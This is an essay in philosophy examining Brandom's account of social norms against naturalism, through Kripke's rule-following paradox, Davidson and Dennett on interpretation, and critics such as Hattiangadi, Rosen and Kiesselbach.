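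Warren's answer appeals to the conditions in which people's cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. This helps explain why oxygen, which also affects how people think, does not count as interference. It is less helpful with the harvest supper, where the custom may be that anything goes. A naturalist could instead look at how the villagers treat their own lapses. If they apologise in the morning for the previous night's greetings, but never apologise at supper for the morning's, they give more weight to their sober responses. This is probably the naturalist's best reply, since it relies only on more facts about what the villagers do. But people can also apologise correctly or incorrectly, so the observer is again relying on a practice that depends on other practices.

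Berg also argues that a deviant function can pass the test of stability. Suppose someone tries the same sum repeatedly and always gives the ordinary answer. A sceptic suggests that she means a function that agrees with quus on every prime-numbered attempt and with plus on all the others. Her answers then fail to match this function only on the prime-numbered attempts. Primes make up 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100 but less than 8 per cent of those up to a million, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero. So her answers are stable for the deviant function as well as for addition. Warren could require the mismatches to stop after some point, but that is a demanding requirement for people who sometimes make mistakes. Berg adapted this objection from a more general one by Guardo (2023), who thinks that dispositional accounts would fail even if they could handle finitude, error and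 normativity.

Lane, in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, objects that dispositional accounts take for granted that different sounds or marks are instances of the same sign. The observer made a similar assumption when she counted twenty instances of one gesture, though no two of the movements were exactly alike. If the villagers' own standards determine which movements count as the same gesture, she has already used one of their norms in describing the evidence.

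The American philosopher David Lewis tried to rule out quus in another way. He held that some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that have them really are alike. Adding treats large numbers the same way as small ones, whereas quadding requires a switch, so adding is the more eligible thing for a person to mean. By this test, rule A is preferable to rule B. But real customs are often less natural than the alternatives. In chess, a pawn moves straight ahead but captures diagonally, although every other piece captures the same way it moves. Someone who inferred the rules from a few games by choosing the most natural ones might well get the pawn wrong.

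### Does "correct" imply "ought"?

Even if a naturalist could say exactly which dispositions count, Kripke would still object that dispositions concern what people will do, whereas meaning addition by "plus" concerns what they should do. Likewise, the observer could report that the villagers would refuse a left hand, but apparently not that a visitor ought to raise the right one.

One response is to deny that correctness involves an "ought". In *Against Content Normativity* (2009), Glüer and Wikforss agree that content is essentially connected to conditions of correctness, but call the connection "normatively innocent". They explain the corresponding point about words in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009). If "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and not to red ones. This sorts uses of the word into two kinds,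 such as true and false, but does not imply that anyone ought to produce either kind. Someone who calls a red door green has said something false. Showing that she has also done something she ought not to have done requires a further premise, perhaps that people ought to tell the truth, and that premise is not part of the meaning of "green".

Daniel Whiting, who thinks that meaning is normative, replies that other obligations can outweigh the obligation to use words correctly, as when there is good reason to lie. Anandi Hattiangadi answers that a genuine obligation would not disappear just because neither the speaker nor the audience cared about the truth. Whiting insists that such a speaker would still be violating an obligation, though not a serious one. Their disagreement seems to rest largely on their intuitions about the word "correct". More importantly, both sides sort the uses of "green"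 in the same way. Anyone who thinks that meaning is normative therefore needs to explain why a theory of meaning requires an "ought" in addition to that sorting.

If no such reason exists, a naturalist needs only a description that sorts gestures correctly. Such a description would answer Kripke's complaint about "should", but it would not solve the problem of error, because an account that counted Smith's 28 as correct would sort her answers wrongly. Glüer and Wikforss do not think their arguments support naturalism.

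Their point carries over to greetings only in part. A left-handed greeting is incorrect because the villagers reject it, not because it is false, and they may think that the greeter ought to have known better. One could trace this "ought" to what people want. A visitor who wants a welcome should raise the right hand, just as someone who wants to stay dry should dress for the rain. A naturalist can accept advice of that kind. This explanation fits less well with a villager who doesn't want company and greets his neighbours carelessly. They will still say that he ought to have used his right hand. The observer can report that they say so, but the report doesn't settle whether they are right.

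### Do norms explain anything?

Glüer and Wikforss also argue that explaining content by rules either leads to a regress of rules, like the one Brandom took from Wittgenstein, or turns talk of following a rule into an "idle label". The phrase comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who worried in 1935 that rules only implicit in behaviour would explain nothing. Brandom avoids the regress by locating norms in practice, so he has to answer Quine's worry.

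Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, takes the worry much further in *Explaining the Normative* (2010), arguing that norms add nothing to the explanation of what people do. Suppose some islanders never eat a certain fish because they believe it is taboo. Their belief, their upbringing and the way they treat offenders explain why nobody eats it, and adding that the fish really is taboo would explain nothing more. Similarly, the villagers raise their right hands because they learned to do so as children and get odd looks when they don't. Reinikainen began his dissertation trying to support Brandom, but Turner's arguments persuaded him that the idea of norms implicit in practices had to be abandoned.

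This argument doesn't establish naturalism as Brandom defines it. If a norm is a fact about how people respond, then it explains whatever that fact explains, just as the temperature of a gas explains whatever the motion of its molecules explains. The argument works better against people who think a norm is something in addition to the responses and helps cause them. Brandom doesn't have to think this, because he distinguishes treating behaviour as subject to norms from explaining its causes.

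The explanation of the taboo also relies on what the islanders believe, and Kripke's problem arises for beliefs as well as words. A sceptic can ask what makes theirs a belief that the fish is always taboo, rather than taboo until some future date. Describing only habits would avoid the question, but people have many habits that they do not treat as correct. Most of the villagers may walk to the well by the same path without thinking that anyone who takes another path has made a mistake. A naturalist still has to say, without using the idea of correctness, what the villagers do differently when someone raises the wrong hand.

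Opponents of naturalism have not shown that a description of behaviour cannot specify what a community treats as correct. They also do not explain what makes rule A the villagers' norm instead of rule B if they only say that it is. Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning addition is a primitive state, unlike any disposition or experience, and called it desperate because it left the nature of that state a mystery. Brandom's later work holds that one can attribute a norm only from within a normative perspective, and critics accuse it of circularity for that reason. Lawson (2025) still treats the paradox as unresolved in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, more than forty years after Kripke's book.

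A visitor to the village who sees a raised hand will probably take it as a greeting, return it, and expect the villagers to keep using the gesture much as people do at home, without thinking of rule B.

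## Is translating a behaviour different in kind from explaining its causes?

Brandom's way of avoiding the dispute about naturalism requires that a visitor who returns a villager's greeting and an observer who films it are doing different kinds of thing with the same gesture. If translating were only a rough way of explaining, useful until somebody worked out the causes, then treating behaviour as social would be only a rough way of treating it as objective.

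### Two accounts of one signal

Brandom's stranger, who makes a certain sound when something red is near, can show how each procedure works. Suppose the sound is "gavo". A causal explanation might describe how a tomato reflects light, how cells in the stranger's eye respond, how her parents trained her to make the sound and how her throat produces it. A physiologist can study the eye without knowing anything about the throat, then combine the findings about each part to predict when she will say "gavo". If she says it of an orange at dusk, the explanation covers that too, because her eyes work differently in poor light. As far as the physiologist is concerned, nothing has gone wrong.

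A translator takes a stranger's "gavo" to mean "that's red". Brandom says she is using our own practices as an "unexplained explainer". She has to explain only how the stranger's practices differ from ours, in a commentary on the translation, and doesn't need to know how English speakers recognise red things. She might note that "gavo" also covers some fruit we would call orange, that there is a separate word for blood, and that nobody uses either word at a funeral. If her commentary doesn't account for something the stranger said at dusk, she will think she has made a mistake.

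Brandom uses "translation" broadly, for any way of turning the ability to take part in one set of practices into the ability to take part in another. Turning a command of German into a command of English is one example, and telling visitors in a guidebook which hand to raise is presumably another.

He also says that translation has to be holistic, meaning that one must translate many things together. We couldn't translate "gavo" alone just by noticing that the stranger reliably says it at red tomatoes, since a sorting machine might beep at them just as reliably. An English speaker who calls a tomato red has also ruled out its being green, and may offer its colour as a reason for thinking it ripe. If the stranger was happy to apply both "gavo" and her word for green to the same tomato, "that's red" would be a bad translation, however reliably she said "gavo" at red things. To find out whether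 she does this, we have to know which of her words means green, and that depends on how we translate still other words.

Brandom's own reason is that our practices depend on one another, like the bow, the nod and the smile, so we generally can't specify them one at a time. A translator therefore can't match one foreign practice with one of ours and leave the rest for later.

### What the two procedures answer to

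Holism alone does not distinguish translation from causal explanation, because physics is holistic too. Donald Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970) illustrates this with length. Suppose that one rod seems to be longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first. We could give up the principle that "longer than" is transitive, but then we couldn't assign lengths to anything. Or we could decide that our test was bad, or that the rods were not rigid. Nobody can measure one rod without assuming a good deal about how rods behave in general.

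Brandom can still make a more modest claim. Once physiologists have a theory, they can describe the stranger's eye and her throat separately, but a translator who knows English perfectly can't translate "gavo" without translating other things the stranger says.

Davidson thinks the important difference between translating a behaviour and explaining its causes is the standard each has to meet. In his view, we have to work out what a person means and what she believes together, by looking for an interpretation that makes her consistent, mostly right and in favour of what is good, "all by our own lights". We do this out of necessity rather than generosity, because we can't tell what someone is wrong about unless she is right about a lot. If a translation has a stranger saying that tomatoes are blue and that her mother is younger than she is, we conclude that the translation is bad, not that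 she is badly misinformed. A causal account of her nerves doesn't have to show that they are reasonable.

Davidson calls this standard the "constitutive ideal of rationality" and infers from it that no strict laws can connect a person's beliefs with physical descriptions of her. Suppose we define the belief that there is life on Mars as a disposition to answer "yes" when asked. This works only if the person understands English, makes the sound on purpose and is responding to what the question means. Each of these conditions is of the same kind as the belief we were trying to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* also explains that interpreters never have all the possible evidence, so they must be ready to revise what they thought a person meant. A strict law linking beliefs to brain states would prevent this by fixing the interpretation in advance.

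Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, objects that this ideal can be understood in very different ways. He thinks Davidson's argument is plausible only because it blurs the difference between two of them, and that no consistent version would support the conclusion about laws. The difficulty appears when we ask how much rationality the ideal demands. Nobody is perfectly consistent, and if we require only as much consistency as people achieve, it seems a psychologist could measure that. But Brandom needs only the difference in standards, not the conclusion about laws, and the example of the nerves is good evidence for that difference.

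But the difference in standards doesn't show that the facts a translator finds are social. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, quotes Davidson comparing rival translations of one speaker to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. We can choose either scale without casting doubt on the reality of temperature. Physicists and translators might likewise use different methods to discover equally objective facts.

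### Method or subject matter?

For Davidson, the difference is one of method. When the stranger says "gavo", there is only one event, which we can describe as a movement of air or as a claim about a tomato. He says events are mental "only as described". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* also takes the underlying issue to be methodological, a matter of how far we must use our own, perhaps parochial, standards of rational behaviour to explain what other people do.

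In the late nineteenth century, German philosophers debated whether the human sciences differ from the natural sciences in their methods or in what they study. Wilhelm Dilthey gave priority to subject matter, arguing in 1883 that we must judge the procedures of the human sciences by what those sciences study. He criticised positivists who took their idea of knowledge from natural science and then denied that great historians had been doing science.

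In 1894 Dilthey distinguished explanation from understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey*, he held that we explain with the intellect alone but understand with all the powers of the mind together. The encyclopedia article *Dilthey, Wilhelm (1833–1911)* describes how he opposed psychologists who built up mental life from elements such as sense-data, joined by hypothetical laws of association. His objection resembles Brandom's contrast between assembling an explanation from parts and translating a whole set of practices. But his point was that these psychologists had misdescribed mental life, which he thought does not come in separate pieces.

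Wilhelm Windelband distinguished the sciences by their method instead. According to *Geisteswissenschaften and Naturwissenschaften*, he assumed that reality is indivisible and held that the natural sciences look for general laws, whereas the cultural sciences study individual things. His fellow neo-Kantian Heinrich Rickert, in a passage that the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reprints, wrote that natural science explains a piece of reality better the more general the concept it uses. A historian wants an account that fits only one object. On this view, we can study the stranger's "gavo" as an instance of colour vision or as what she said on the morning a ship with red sails arrived.

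Brandom would welcome the idea that two methods can apply to the same thing. But Windelband's two methods, seeking general laws and describing particular events, don't correspond to explanation and translation. An engineer can explain what caused one particular bridge to collapse, and a dictionary is as general as many scientific laws.

In a note, Brandom says his distinction is plausibly the one between explanation and understanding, which might also be the one between things that have natures and things that have histories. That last contrast sounds like a difference of subject matter, but to be consistent, he must mean that something has a history, in this sense, because of how a community treats it. His comparison with Habermas's distinction between control and conversation fits his argument better, because people can either try to control a stranger or converse with the same stranger.

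### The tree and the record-changer

If the difference between translating and explaining lies in what we do, we should be able to do either to anything, and Brandom accepts this. He takes it as an ideal of natural science that every event in space and time, including every utterance, has a causal explanation. He also makes the less obvious claim that we can translate anything. We can take the groaning of a branch to express exhaustion, or a record-changer (the mechanism in a record player that puts on the next disc) to be telling us that the record is over. We can also give a tree or a rock a social role, such as that of an oracle.

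Brandom admits that such things would be second-class members of our community, because they can take part in few of our practices, and not very well. He calls the awkwardness of translating them "strain", and thinks it explains why we seldom do it. Strain also arises when we treat an utterance as merely caused but can't find the causes. Infants, cats and temperamental cars are borderline cases. In his view, the things we translate differ from the things we explain causally only in how convenient it is to treat them that way. If we wanted to hear the wind in the tree's branches as advice and argument, the only obstacle would be finding a translation scheme that made the tree sound sensible.

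The oracle involves less translation than it seems to. Villagers might agree that a groan from the tree before noon means nobody should travel that day. The tree then has a social role, much as a tossed coin does in deciding which football team kicks off. But nobody asks the coin for its reasons or tells it that it has made a mistake. A thing can have a role in a practice without being subject to the practice's norms, so giving the tree a role isn't enough to make it one of us.

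Suppose that the villagers go further and treat the tree as an adviser. They translate a groan as "go north", and the travellers who follow this advice find the road flooded. When the travellers complain, the wind rises and the tree groans again. The villagers could translate this groan as "I hadn't heard about the flood", but the next one comes during a conversation about cheese, where neither translation fits. To keep making sense of the groans, the villagers would have to give the same noise a new meaning almost every time, and all the sense would come from them. With the stranger, a short list of words and a commentary will usually also work for things she hasn't said yet.

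This difference between the stranger and the tree seems to be objective by Brandom's own definition, because the villagers didn't create it by treating them differently. A community that revered the tree might be satisfied with whatever meaning its priests gave the groans, but the priests still wouldn't have a scheme that gave the next groan a sensible meaning in advance.

### Patterns that people can miss

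Dennett's view on this point changed in emphasis. *Intentional Systems* (1971), the paper that Brandom cites, describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, one traces the effects of currents and switches. From the design stance, one follows the program and assumes that each part does its job. From the intentional stance, one asks which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals and its information about the board. The same person could take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. Dennett says that the decision to adopt the intentional stance is pragmatic and "not intrinsically right or wrong".

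This is close to Brandom's claim about convenience, but taking the intentional stance towards something differs from translating it. A hunter who works out what a deer has seen and where it wants to go is taking the intentional stance. He doesn't hold the deer to any norm. If it does something unexpected, he changes his prediction and doesn't think the deer owes anyone an explanation. Taking Dennett's stance therefore doesn't bring the deer into the hunter's community, whereas translation is supposed to do so.

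Dennett also pointed out that a player who refuses to take the intentional stance towards the computer will have to accept its checkmates. *Real Patterns* explains why refusing puts the player at a disadvantage. Dennett's example is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots, in which blocks of ten black and ten white dots alternate to form five black bars, with a few dots the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, while describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can come up with it. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we can't see, and those patterns would have been "there all along".

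Dennett applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, is on if exactly three are, and is off otherwise. In principle, one could arrange the cells to form a computer that plays chess. Someone who knew only the rule could predict every cell perfectly, but would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who realised that the cells were playing chess could predict the next move by looking for a good one. This takes far less work, though the prediction might be wrong if the program plays badly or stray cells damage the computer. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* discusses a related point Dennett made in reply to Robert Nozick, that even an alien that could calculate all the physical causes would miss something real if it never took the intentional stance.

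On this account, strain has an objective basis. The translation of the stranger is much shorter than a complete record of her utterances, while the translation of the tree is about as long as the record of its groans. Millhouse (2021) proposes a related test of how hard it is to faithfully interpret a physical system as having a particular pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short computer program can do the interpreting. Millhouse argues that this test supports a stronger realism about patterns than Dennett's does.

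We need a further condition to rule out the record-changer, because "it tells us when the record is over" is a short and reliable translation of what it does. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that concepts like belief are legitimate only when they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A person can tell us that a record is over by saying so, pointing at it or lifting the needle, and these movements have little in common except what she is telling us. A record-changer makes the same movements each time, so we lose nothing by describing only the mechanism.

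Brandom could reply that a translation is short only relative to our own practices, since people with very different practices might find our stranger baffling and somebody else easy to translate. That is true, but it doesn't make the difference social, because the length of a translation also depends on the behaviour being translated. Our community can change which strangers it finds easy to translate by changing its practices, but it can't make the tree easy to translate by agreeing that it is.

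Dennett does leave the observer some choice between interpretations. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman named Ella differently, so they sometimes disagree about what she will do. Brown might expect her to order the steak and Jones the lobster. If each is right often enough, and neither can improve by studying his failures, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs. But both interpretations have to predict her behaviour better than chance, and being popular doesn't make them do so. Dennett remarks that although people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers see, nobody has done so by betting on them.

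### An objective difficulty

Brandom answers the charge that an objective difference lies beneath the social one when he discusses communities whose members keep inventing new things to say and do, and so make new practices possible. He says that finding the causes of their behaviour is so much harder than translating it that we may reasonably treat this difference in convenience as a difference in kind. But he holds that it remains a difference in how we treat things, "based on the objective difficulty of discovering adequate causal accounts".

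The general principle is sound. Two countries may agree on a river as their border because it is hard to cross. That difficulty is objective, but the border is social, and the countries could have put it somewhere else. The clan that chose descent as its test for membership is similar.

But Brandom is wrong to base the case for translating the stranger on how hard it is to explain her behaviour causally. Storms are hard to explain causally, and nobody concludes that we should translate them. A record-changer is easy both to explain and to translate. The stranger is worth translating because translation works well, which may be so even if her behaviour turns out to be easy to explain. Brandom himself notes that objective processes sometimes produce new types of behaviour too. The difficulty of finding causes also depends on how much we know, so it may shrink as physiology improves, but the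 pattern in the stranger's speech would still be there.

The answer also helps the naturalist. If translation works for the stranger and fails for the tree because of how each behaves, a naturalist can propose that this difference in behaviour separates social practices from mere regularities. Brandom could reply that the difference comes in degrees. A cat is easier to translate than a tree and harder than an infant who is starting to talk, and their behaviour doesn't seem to dictate where a community must draw the line. But people also decide how high hills must be to count as mountains, and that doesn't make their relative heights a social matter. At most, the argument from degrees supports the claim that the exact boundary is social.

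Brandom's case is stronger if translation serves a purpose that causal explanation doesn't, because then the two are not competing ways of doing the same thing. Comparing their convenience assumes a purpose they share, such as prediction. In his lecture notes *Naturalism Week 12*, Brandom (2006) criticises philosophers who treat ways of talking as tools for purposes that people could have specified before they talked in those ways. Some purposes become available only with a new way of talking. For example, an ancient Roman governor, however well-intentioned, could not have set out to respect his subjects' human rights.

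We may translate the stranger's words in order to persuade her, take her advice or find out whether she agrees with us, and we can't want these things while regarding her sounds only as effects. A physiologist might predict her next "gavo" better than any translator. But if she told him that he had mistaken an orange for a tomato, he would have to translate her remark before he could consider whether she was right.

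## Is Brandom's position neutral on naturalism?

In Brandom's 1979 argument, whether the stranger's sounds belong to a social practice depends on whether some community translates them. But translating is also behaviour. When the physiologist stops recording the stranger's sounds and starts arguing with her about the tomato, he answers her, waits for her reply and perhaps takes back what he said. We can therefore ask whether it is an objective fact or a social one that a community translates the sounds. Brandom doesn't address this question directly, and both answers create problems for him.

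### Is it an objective fact that we translate?

Suppose it is an objective fact that we translate the stranger. Then we would be translating her whatever anyone took us to be doing, and we could be wrong about it ourselves. Brandom's remarks on membership suggest this view, because he says that people can make false statements about who belongs to their community, while their behaviour determines who does. But the naturalist would then be right. She may have looked for the norm only in the stranger's behaviour and would now have to look at ours as well, but she would still find an objective fact.

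Brandom could reply that the stranger's practice would still depend on a community's response, as a public holiday does. That is true, but it doesn't count against the naturalist, whose account of greetings was already about responses.

Suppose instead that whether we are translating the stranger is a social matter. Then we are translating her only if some community, perhaps one that watches us talk to her, treats our behaviour as translating. If it is an objective fact that this second community treats us that way, the naturalist wins after two steps instead of one. If it is not, a third community must treat the second as treating us as translators, and so on without end.

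In his 1983 paper on Heidegger, Brandom comes closer to the social answer. He says that people take things to be one thing or another through public performances that are themselves part of social practices. One of Heidegger's examples is the arrow that a car uses to signal a turn. A pedestrian takes the arrow as a signal by giving way or standing still. But a pedestrian might also stand still to tie a shoelace. On Brandom's account, a performance counts as giving way because the community responds to it as giving way, or would respond that way. For example, the driver might respond by nodding and driving on. The nod is also a performance, so it too needs a response before it counts as an acknowledgement.

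Some endless series are harmless. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, true that this is true, and so on, and the rain settles every item. Nothing settles every item in the series of communities, because what each community is doing depends on how the next one treats it, and so no stage settles any of the others.

### Can a community judge its own case?

One way to stop the series is to say that we can treat our own behaviour as translating, without needing anybody else to do so. Brandom's idea of a self-adjudicating category seems to offer this. If a community, like the judiciary in his comparison, has final authority over its own case, we don't need a second community, let alone an infinite number of them.

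But having the last word on a question is different from having the last word on whether one has answered it. Suppose the constitution gives a court authority over the limits of its own powers, and its nine judges vote five to four that it may hear a certain kind of case. That authority doesn't mean they have ruled only if they later rule that they have. Somebody who doubted the result could ask them to confirm it, and could then doubt the confirmation. In practice, people count the votes and act on the result.

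A community that decides whether it is translating must do something that counts as deciding. Calling the category self-adjudicating specifies who decides, but doesn't explain what their deciding consists in. It replaces an infinite regress with a circular explanation, in which our treatment of the stranger is translation because we treat it as translation. Whether we do treat it as translation is the question we started with.

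Brandom might accept circularity here, since he already allows for it in practices like the bow, the nod and the smile. Perhaps we also need no independent proof that we are translating. In practice, we ask the stranger what she meant, correct one another's versions of it and carry on. But in such circular cases Brandom relies on objective regularities in place of an outside test, and the naturalist wants to describe those same regularities.

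Brandom could also say that his claim is only about the order in which we understand things. In his reply to Habermas, he says that facts don't generally depend causally on thinkers, but that nobody can understand what a fact is without understanding the practice of making claims. Similarly, perhaps nobody can understand what translating is without being able to take part in it. This stops the regress, since we can already take part. But the naturalist can accept all of this. A child may have to learn to measure before she understands what length is, even though rods have lengths whether or not anyone measures them.

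Neither reply avoids the regress without giving up the claim that there is no objective fact about who has norms. The appeal to participants is more promising, but it works only if participants do something that a list of regularities leaves out. Brandom's critics pressed him on this after he published *Making It Explicit* in 1994.

### Do attitudes explain norms?

In that book Brandom explains normative statuses, such as being correct or being committed to a claim, in terms of practical attitudes, which are ways of treating people and performances as having those statuses. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, finds three layers in the explanation. A performance has its status because people attribute that status to it, they attribute it by adopting a practical attitude, and in the simplest case they adopt the attitude by being disposed to punish. Brandom imagines early hominids who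 can't yet talk and who treat a performance as incorrect by hitting the performer with a stick.

Hattiangadi asks what such creatures could be punishing. John points at something and says "that's red". Emma hears him and later punishes him. She may have held him to a commitment to say that the thing was not blue, or to a commitment to say that it was not "grue", a word that applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Her behaviour fits both commitments, which is the gerrymandering problem again. She can't have had one of them in mind, because she is supposed to have no concepts yet. If we give her concepts, we have to say what makes her applications of them correct, and the regress of rules begins.

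In *Who Makes the Rules Around Here?* (1997), Gideon Rosen had already objected that Brandom's account of correctness is circular. People can treat a performance as correct by mistake, so Brandom has to say that it is correct when it would be correct to treat it as correct. Rosen compared this, in a line that Kiesselbach quotes, to saying that a painting is "an authentic Vermeer just in case it is correctly attributed to Vermeer". That is true, but it doesn't explain what makes a painting a Vermeer, since the attribution is correct only because Vermeer painted the picture.

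Together these objections form a dilemma. If Brandom describes attitudes without normative words, the attitudes fit indefinitely many norms. If he uses normative words, he assumes what he set out to explain. Each option also favours one side of the dispute about naturalism. If a non-normative description of attitudes is enough to fix the norms, the naturalist is right. If only a normative description will do, the non-naturalist is right that no account of what people do yields an "ought" unless it already contains one. In 1979 Brandom spoke of a community "responding to" a gesture "as a correct performance" without saying which kind of description he meant, but he has to specify this to answer the dilemma.

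In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom denies that we can replace talk of normative statuses with talk of the attitudes people actually adopt, or of regularities in those attitudes. We can replace it only with talk of how it is *proper* to adopt and alter attitudes. He doesn't regard this as a defect, because "we are always already inside the game of giving and asking for reasons". A theorist who describes the hominids in his example speaks a language with norms of her own, and she assesses what they do from within it.

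Hattiangadi considers this answer and rejects it. It makes sense for an anthropologist who has to use her own standards to interpret a distant people, but Brandom invented the hominids to show what a community must be like before anybody in it can state a norm. If they have norms only because we attribute norms to them, people who can state norms have to come first, whereas Brandom wanted to explain stated norms by unstated ones. He says that, on the right interpretation, the hominids' norms are the product of their own activity and not of the theorist's. But there are many interpretations of Emma, and he still has to say what makes one of them right.

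Perhaps Brandom takes norms as basic. *Making It Explicit* is mostly a detailed theory of meaning that starts from practices that already have norms, and *Brandom on the sources of normativity* describes the book's aim as showing that the concept of a social norm can serve as a primitive. The same article counts the first chapter, where Brandom discusses norms in general, among the least satisfactory parts of the book. Hattiangadi allows that someone could start this way. She objects that Brandom also claims to meet Wittgenstein's challenge, and a philosopher who declines to explain norms hasn't met it.

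### Are normative concepts like laws of nature?

Brandom also defends taking normative concepts for granted by analogy with concepts of law and necessity. The analogy draws on Kant's response to Hume, which Brandom (2026) recounts in *On the Way to a Pragmatist Theory of the Categories*. Hume thought that he fully understood ordinary descriptions of things but could find no justification for the laws that were supposed to connect them. Kant noticed that Newton's concepts of force and mass don't make sense apart from the law that force equals mass times acceleration. Someone who gave up the law would no longer mean quite the same thing by "force". So nobody, including Hume, can understand such descriptions first and then wonder whether there are any laws.

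Laurier explains how Brandom's argument carries over to norms. If people couldn't have any non-normative concepts unless normative ones made sense too, we may use normative concepts freely in a theory of meaning. Laurier also reports Rosen's 2001 reply that even if we grant that a concept is legitimate and irreducible, we still need an account of how it works. Laurier thinks philosophers have made a good deal of progress on necessity over the past fifty years or so, but no comparable progress on normativity.

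The analogy also supports the non-naturalist less than it seems to. If Kant is right, we can't describe falling bodies without concepts of law, but few people would infer that the laws of motion are not objective. A naturalist could likewise accept that nobody can describe anything without relying on norms and still hold that norms are objective facts.

### Kiesselbach's circle

Kiesselbach defends Brandom by admitting the circularity and arguing that it is harmless. He assumes that people's attitudes influence one another and tend to converge. He also assumes that anyone who says that something is correct, including a philosopher, thereby shows an attitude of her own, which influences everybody else's.

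His main example is paper money. A dollar note has value because enough people are willing to exchange goods for it, and because it has value, each of them is right to accept it. This circularity is in how markets work, not in our explanation of them. Someone can still be wrong about value, for instance by thinking that a new Rolls-Royce is worth only $1,000. Traders don't need to punish such mistakes, and they have no reason to, because one person's bad bargain is usually good for somebody else.

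Suppose a theorist watching a small market says a certain note is worth one loaf of bread, when the traders think it is worth two. If she means it, they will hurry to sell her loaves for one note each. Either the price will move towards hers or, in a larger market, she will end up poor. She can't keep them away by saying she was only describing the market, because if she is honest and rational, she will be glad to make the deals.

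Kiesselbach thinks that statements about meaning work the same way. A diner orders water and gets tea, because the waiter uses "water" for any liquid that is at least 99 per cent H<sub>2</sub>O. The diner tells him that in a restaurant "water" means the clear stuff, and the waiter goes along with this. The diner's statement helps to make this what the word means between them from then on.

Hattiangadi had already given a reason to doubt the comparison with money in a note on Rosen. She grants that people can create something like money by treating it as money. But an account of money can draw on what people believe and want, whereas Brandom is trying to explain how beliefs come to have content. Kiesselbach avoids this problem by starting from dispositions to exchange things rather than beliefs about their worth, but that brings back the question of which norm the dispositions fit. He answers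 that the puzzle was how a performance can be a mistake, which he thinks the feedback explains. It was never how a finite creature can have a disposition without limit, since clocks and computers have them too.

The feedback explains how people come to agree, but it is less clear that it explains why what they agree on is correct. When Kiesselbach says that a step in counting is wrong, he adds his own attitude to a system of attitudes that might have settled differently. He concedes that his defence turns Brandom's account from an explanation of norms into a description of what people do when they talk about norms. He now regards the original request for an explanation as a bad question, which is unlikely to satisfy Rosen.

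Kiesselbach doesn't restore neutrality either. He says his account counts against reducing statements about meaning to other statements. He argues that a Martian who knew the position of every particle on Earth might predict everything we said and still not know, in the full sense, what our words meant, because it could not join in our practices. A naturalist can agree that calling a note worth one loaf does more than describe it. Shouting "the ice is thin!" also does more than describe the ice, but the warning is true because of how thick the ice is. The naturalist will say that statements about value are true because of what people are willing to exchange, and Kiesselbach's example gives her no reason to look for anything else.

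### Norms that no community made

Even a complete answer to these objections would cover only the norms inherent in social practices. In a note to the 1979 paper, Brandom says he believes his approach offers "a quite general account" of norms, but that showing this would involve discussing how moral norms relate to other social norms, which he doesn't want to do.

The restriction matters because non-naturalists can most easily accept a social account when it is about greetings. Moore could have agreed that a community decides how its members greet one another, since his claim was about goodness. If Brandom's settlement applies only to greetings and the use of words, it doesn't resolve the dispute about morality, but extending it to morality would mean taking a side. Suppose a community treats flogging servants as correct, and always would. On an account like the one he gives of greetings,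 flogging servants is correct there. Many non-naturalists would say it is wrong whatever the community does, and would see the extended account as a rejection of their view.

Brandom's later work moves towards the extension. In his lecture *PreHegelian Stages in the History of Normativity*, Brandom describes Hegel as starting with the norms for using concepts, then going on to the norms of intentional action and only then to moral norms. He reads Hegel as thinking that people institute normative statuses socially. Although Brandom is describing Hegel's view, Kiesselbach thinks it is clear that Brandom also believes people's attitudes can together be enough to produce such statuses.

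### Which side is Brandom on?

Many non-naturalists could agree with Brandom that every event, including every utterance, has a causal explanation in principle, so in saying this he concedes less to naturalists than he seems to. Someone who thinks that cruelty is wrong in a way no science could discover needn't think that its wrongness causes anything.

Brandom concedes much less to the non-naturalist, since he says that the difference between the realm of nature and the realm of freedom is "not an ontological one". He also denies the naturalist's claim that there is an objective fact about whether a body of behaviour has norms in it. He calls his view a *via media*, a middle way that accommodates what motivates each side, and it may be one. But it isn't neutral, because it contradicts both sides, and he needs evidence for it as much as they do for their views.

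In the 2026 essay, Brandom places himself on the left of a division that Rorty drew among admirers of Wilfrid Sellars. Those on the right, including Ruth Millikan and Paul Churchland, follow Sellars's remark that in describing and explaining the world, "science is the measure of all things". Those on the left, including Rorty and John McDowell, care more about Sellars's idea that to call something knowledge is to place it among reasons. Brandom calls this idea a "normative nonnaturalism about semantics". Since language was Brandom's main case in 1979, this is hard to reconcile with a claim to be neutral. But the scientific naturalism he rejects in the essay is a stronger doctrine than the naturalism of the 1979 paper. It makes science the authority on what there really is, and one could reject that and still think that a norm is a plain fact about how villagers behave.

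Following Sellars, Brandom also says in the essay that some concepts make explicit the framework within which we describe the world, rather than describing the world themselves. Sellars counts "ought", "necessarily" and "means" among them. People who assume that every legitimate concept must describe something tend to err by either inventing peculiar facts for normative statements to describe or denying that normative statements can be true. Brandom traces this dispute to the assumption that any true statement must be a description, much as in 1979 he traced a similar dispute to the assumption that any difference between norms and facts must be objective.

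The newer diagnosis is easier to defend because it does not lead to a regress. It could be an ordinary fact about how people talk that they use "ought" and "red" for different purposes, and a naturalist might therefore be happy to study it.

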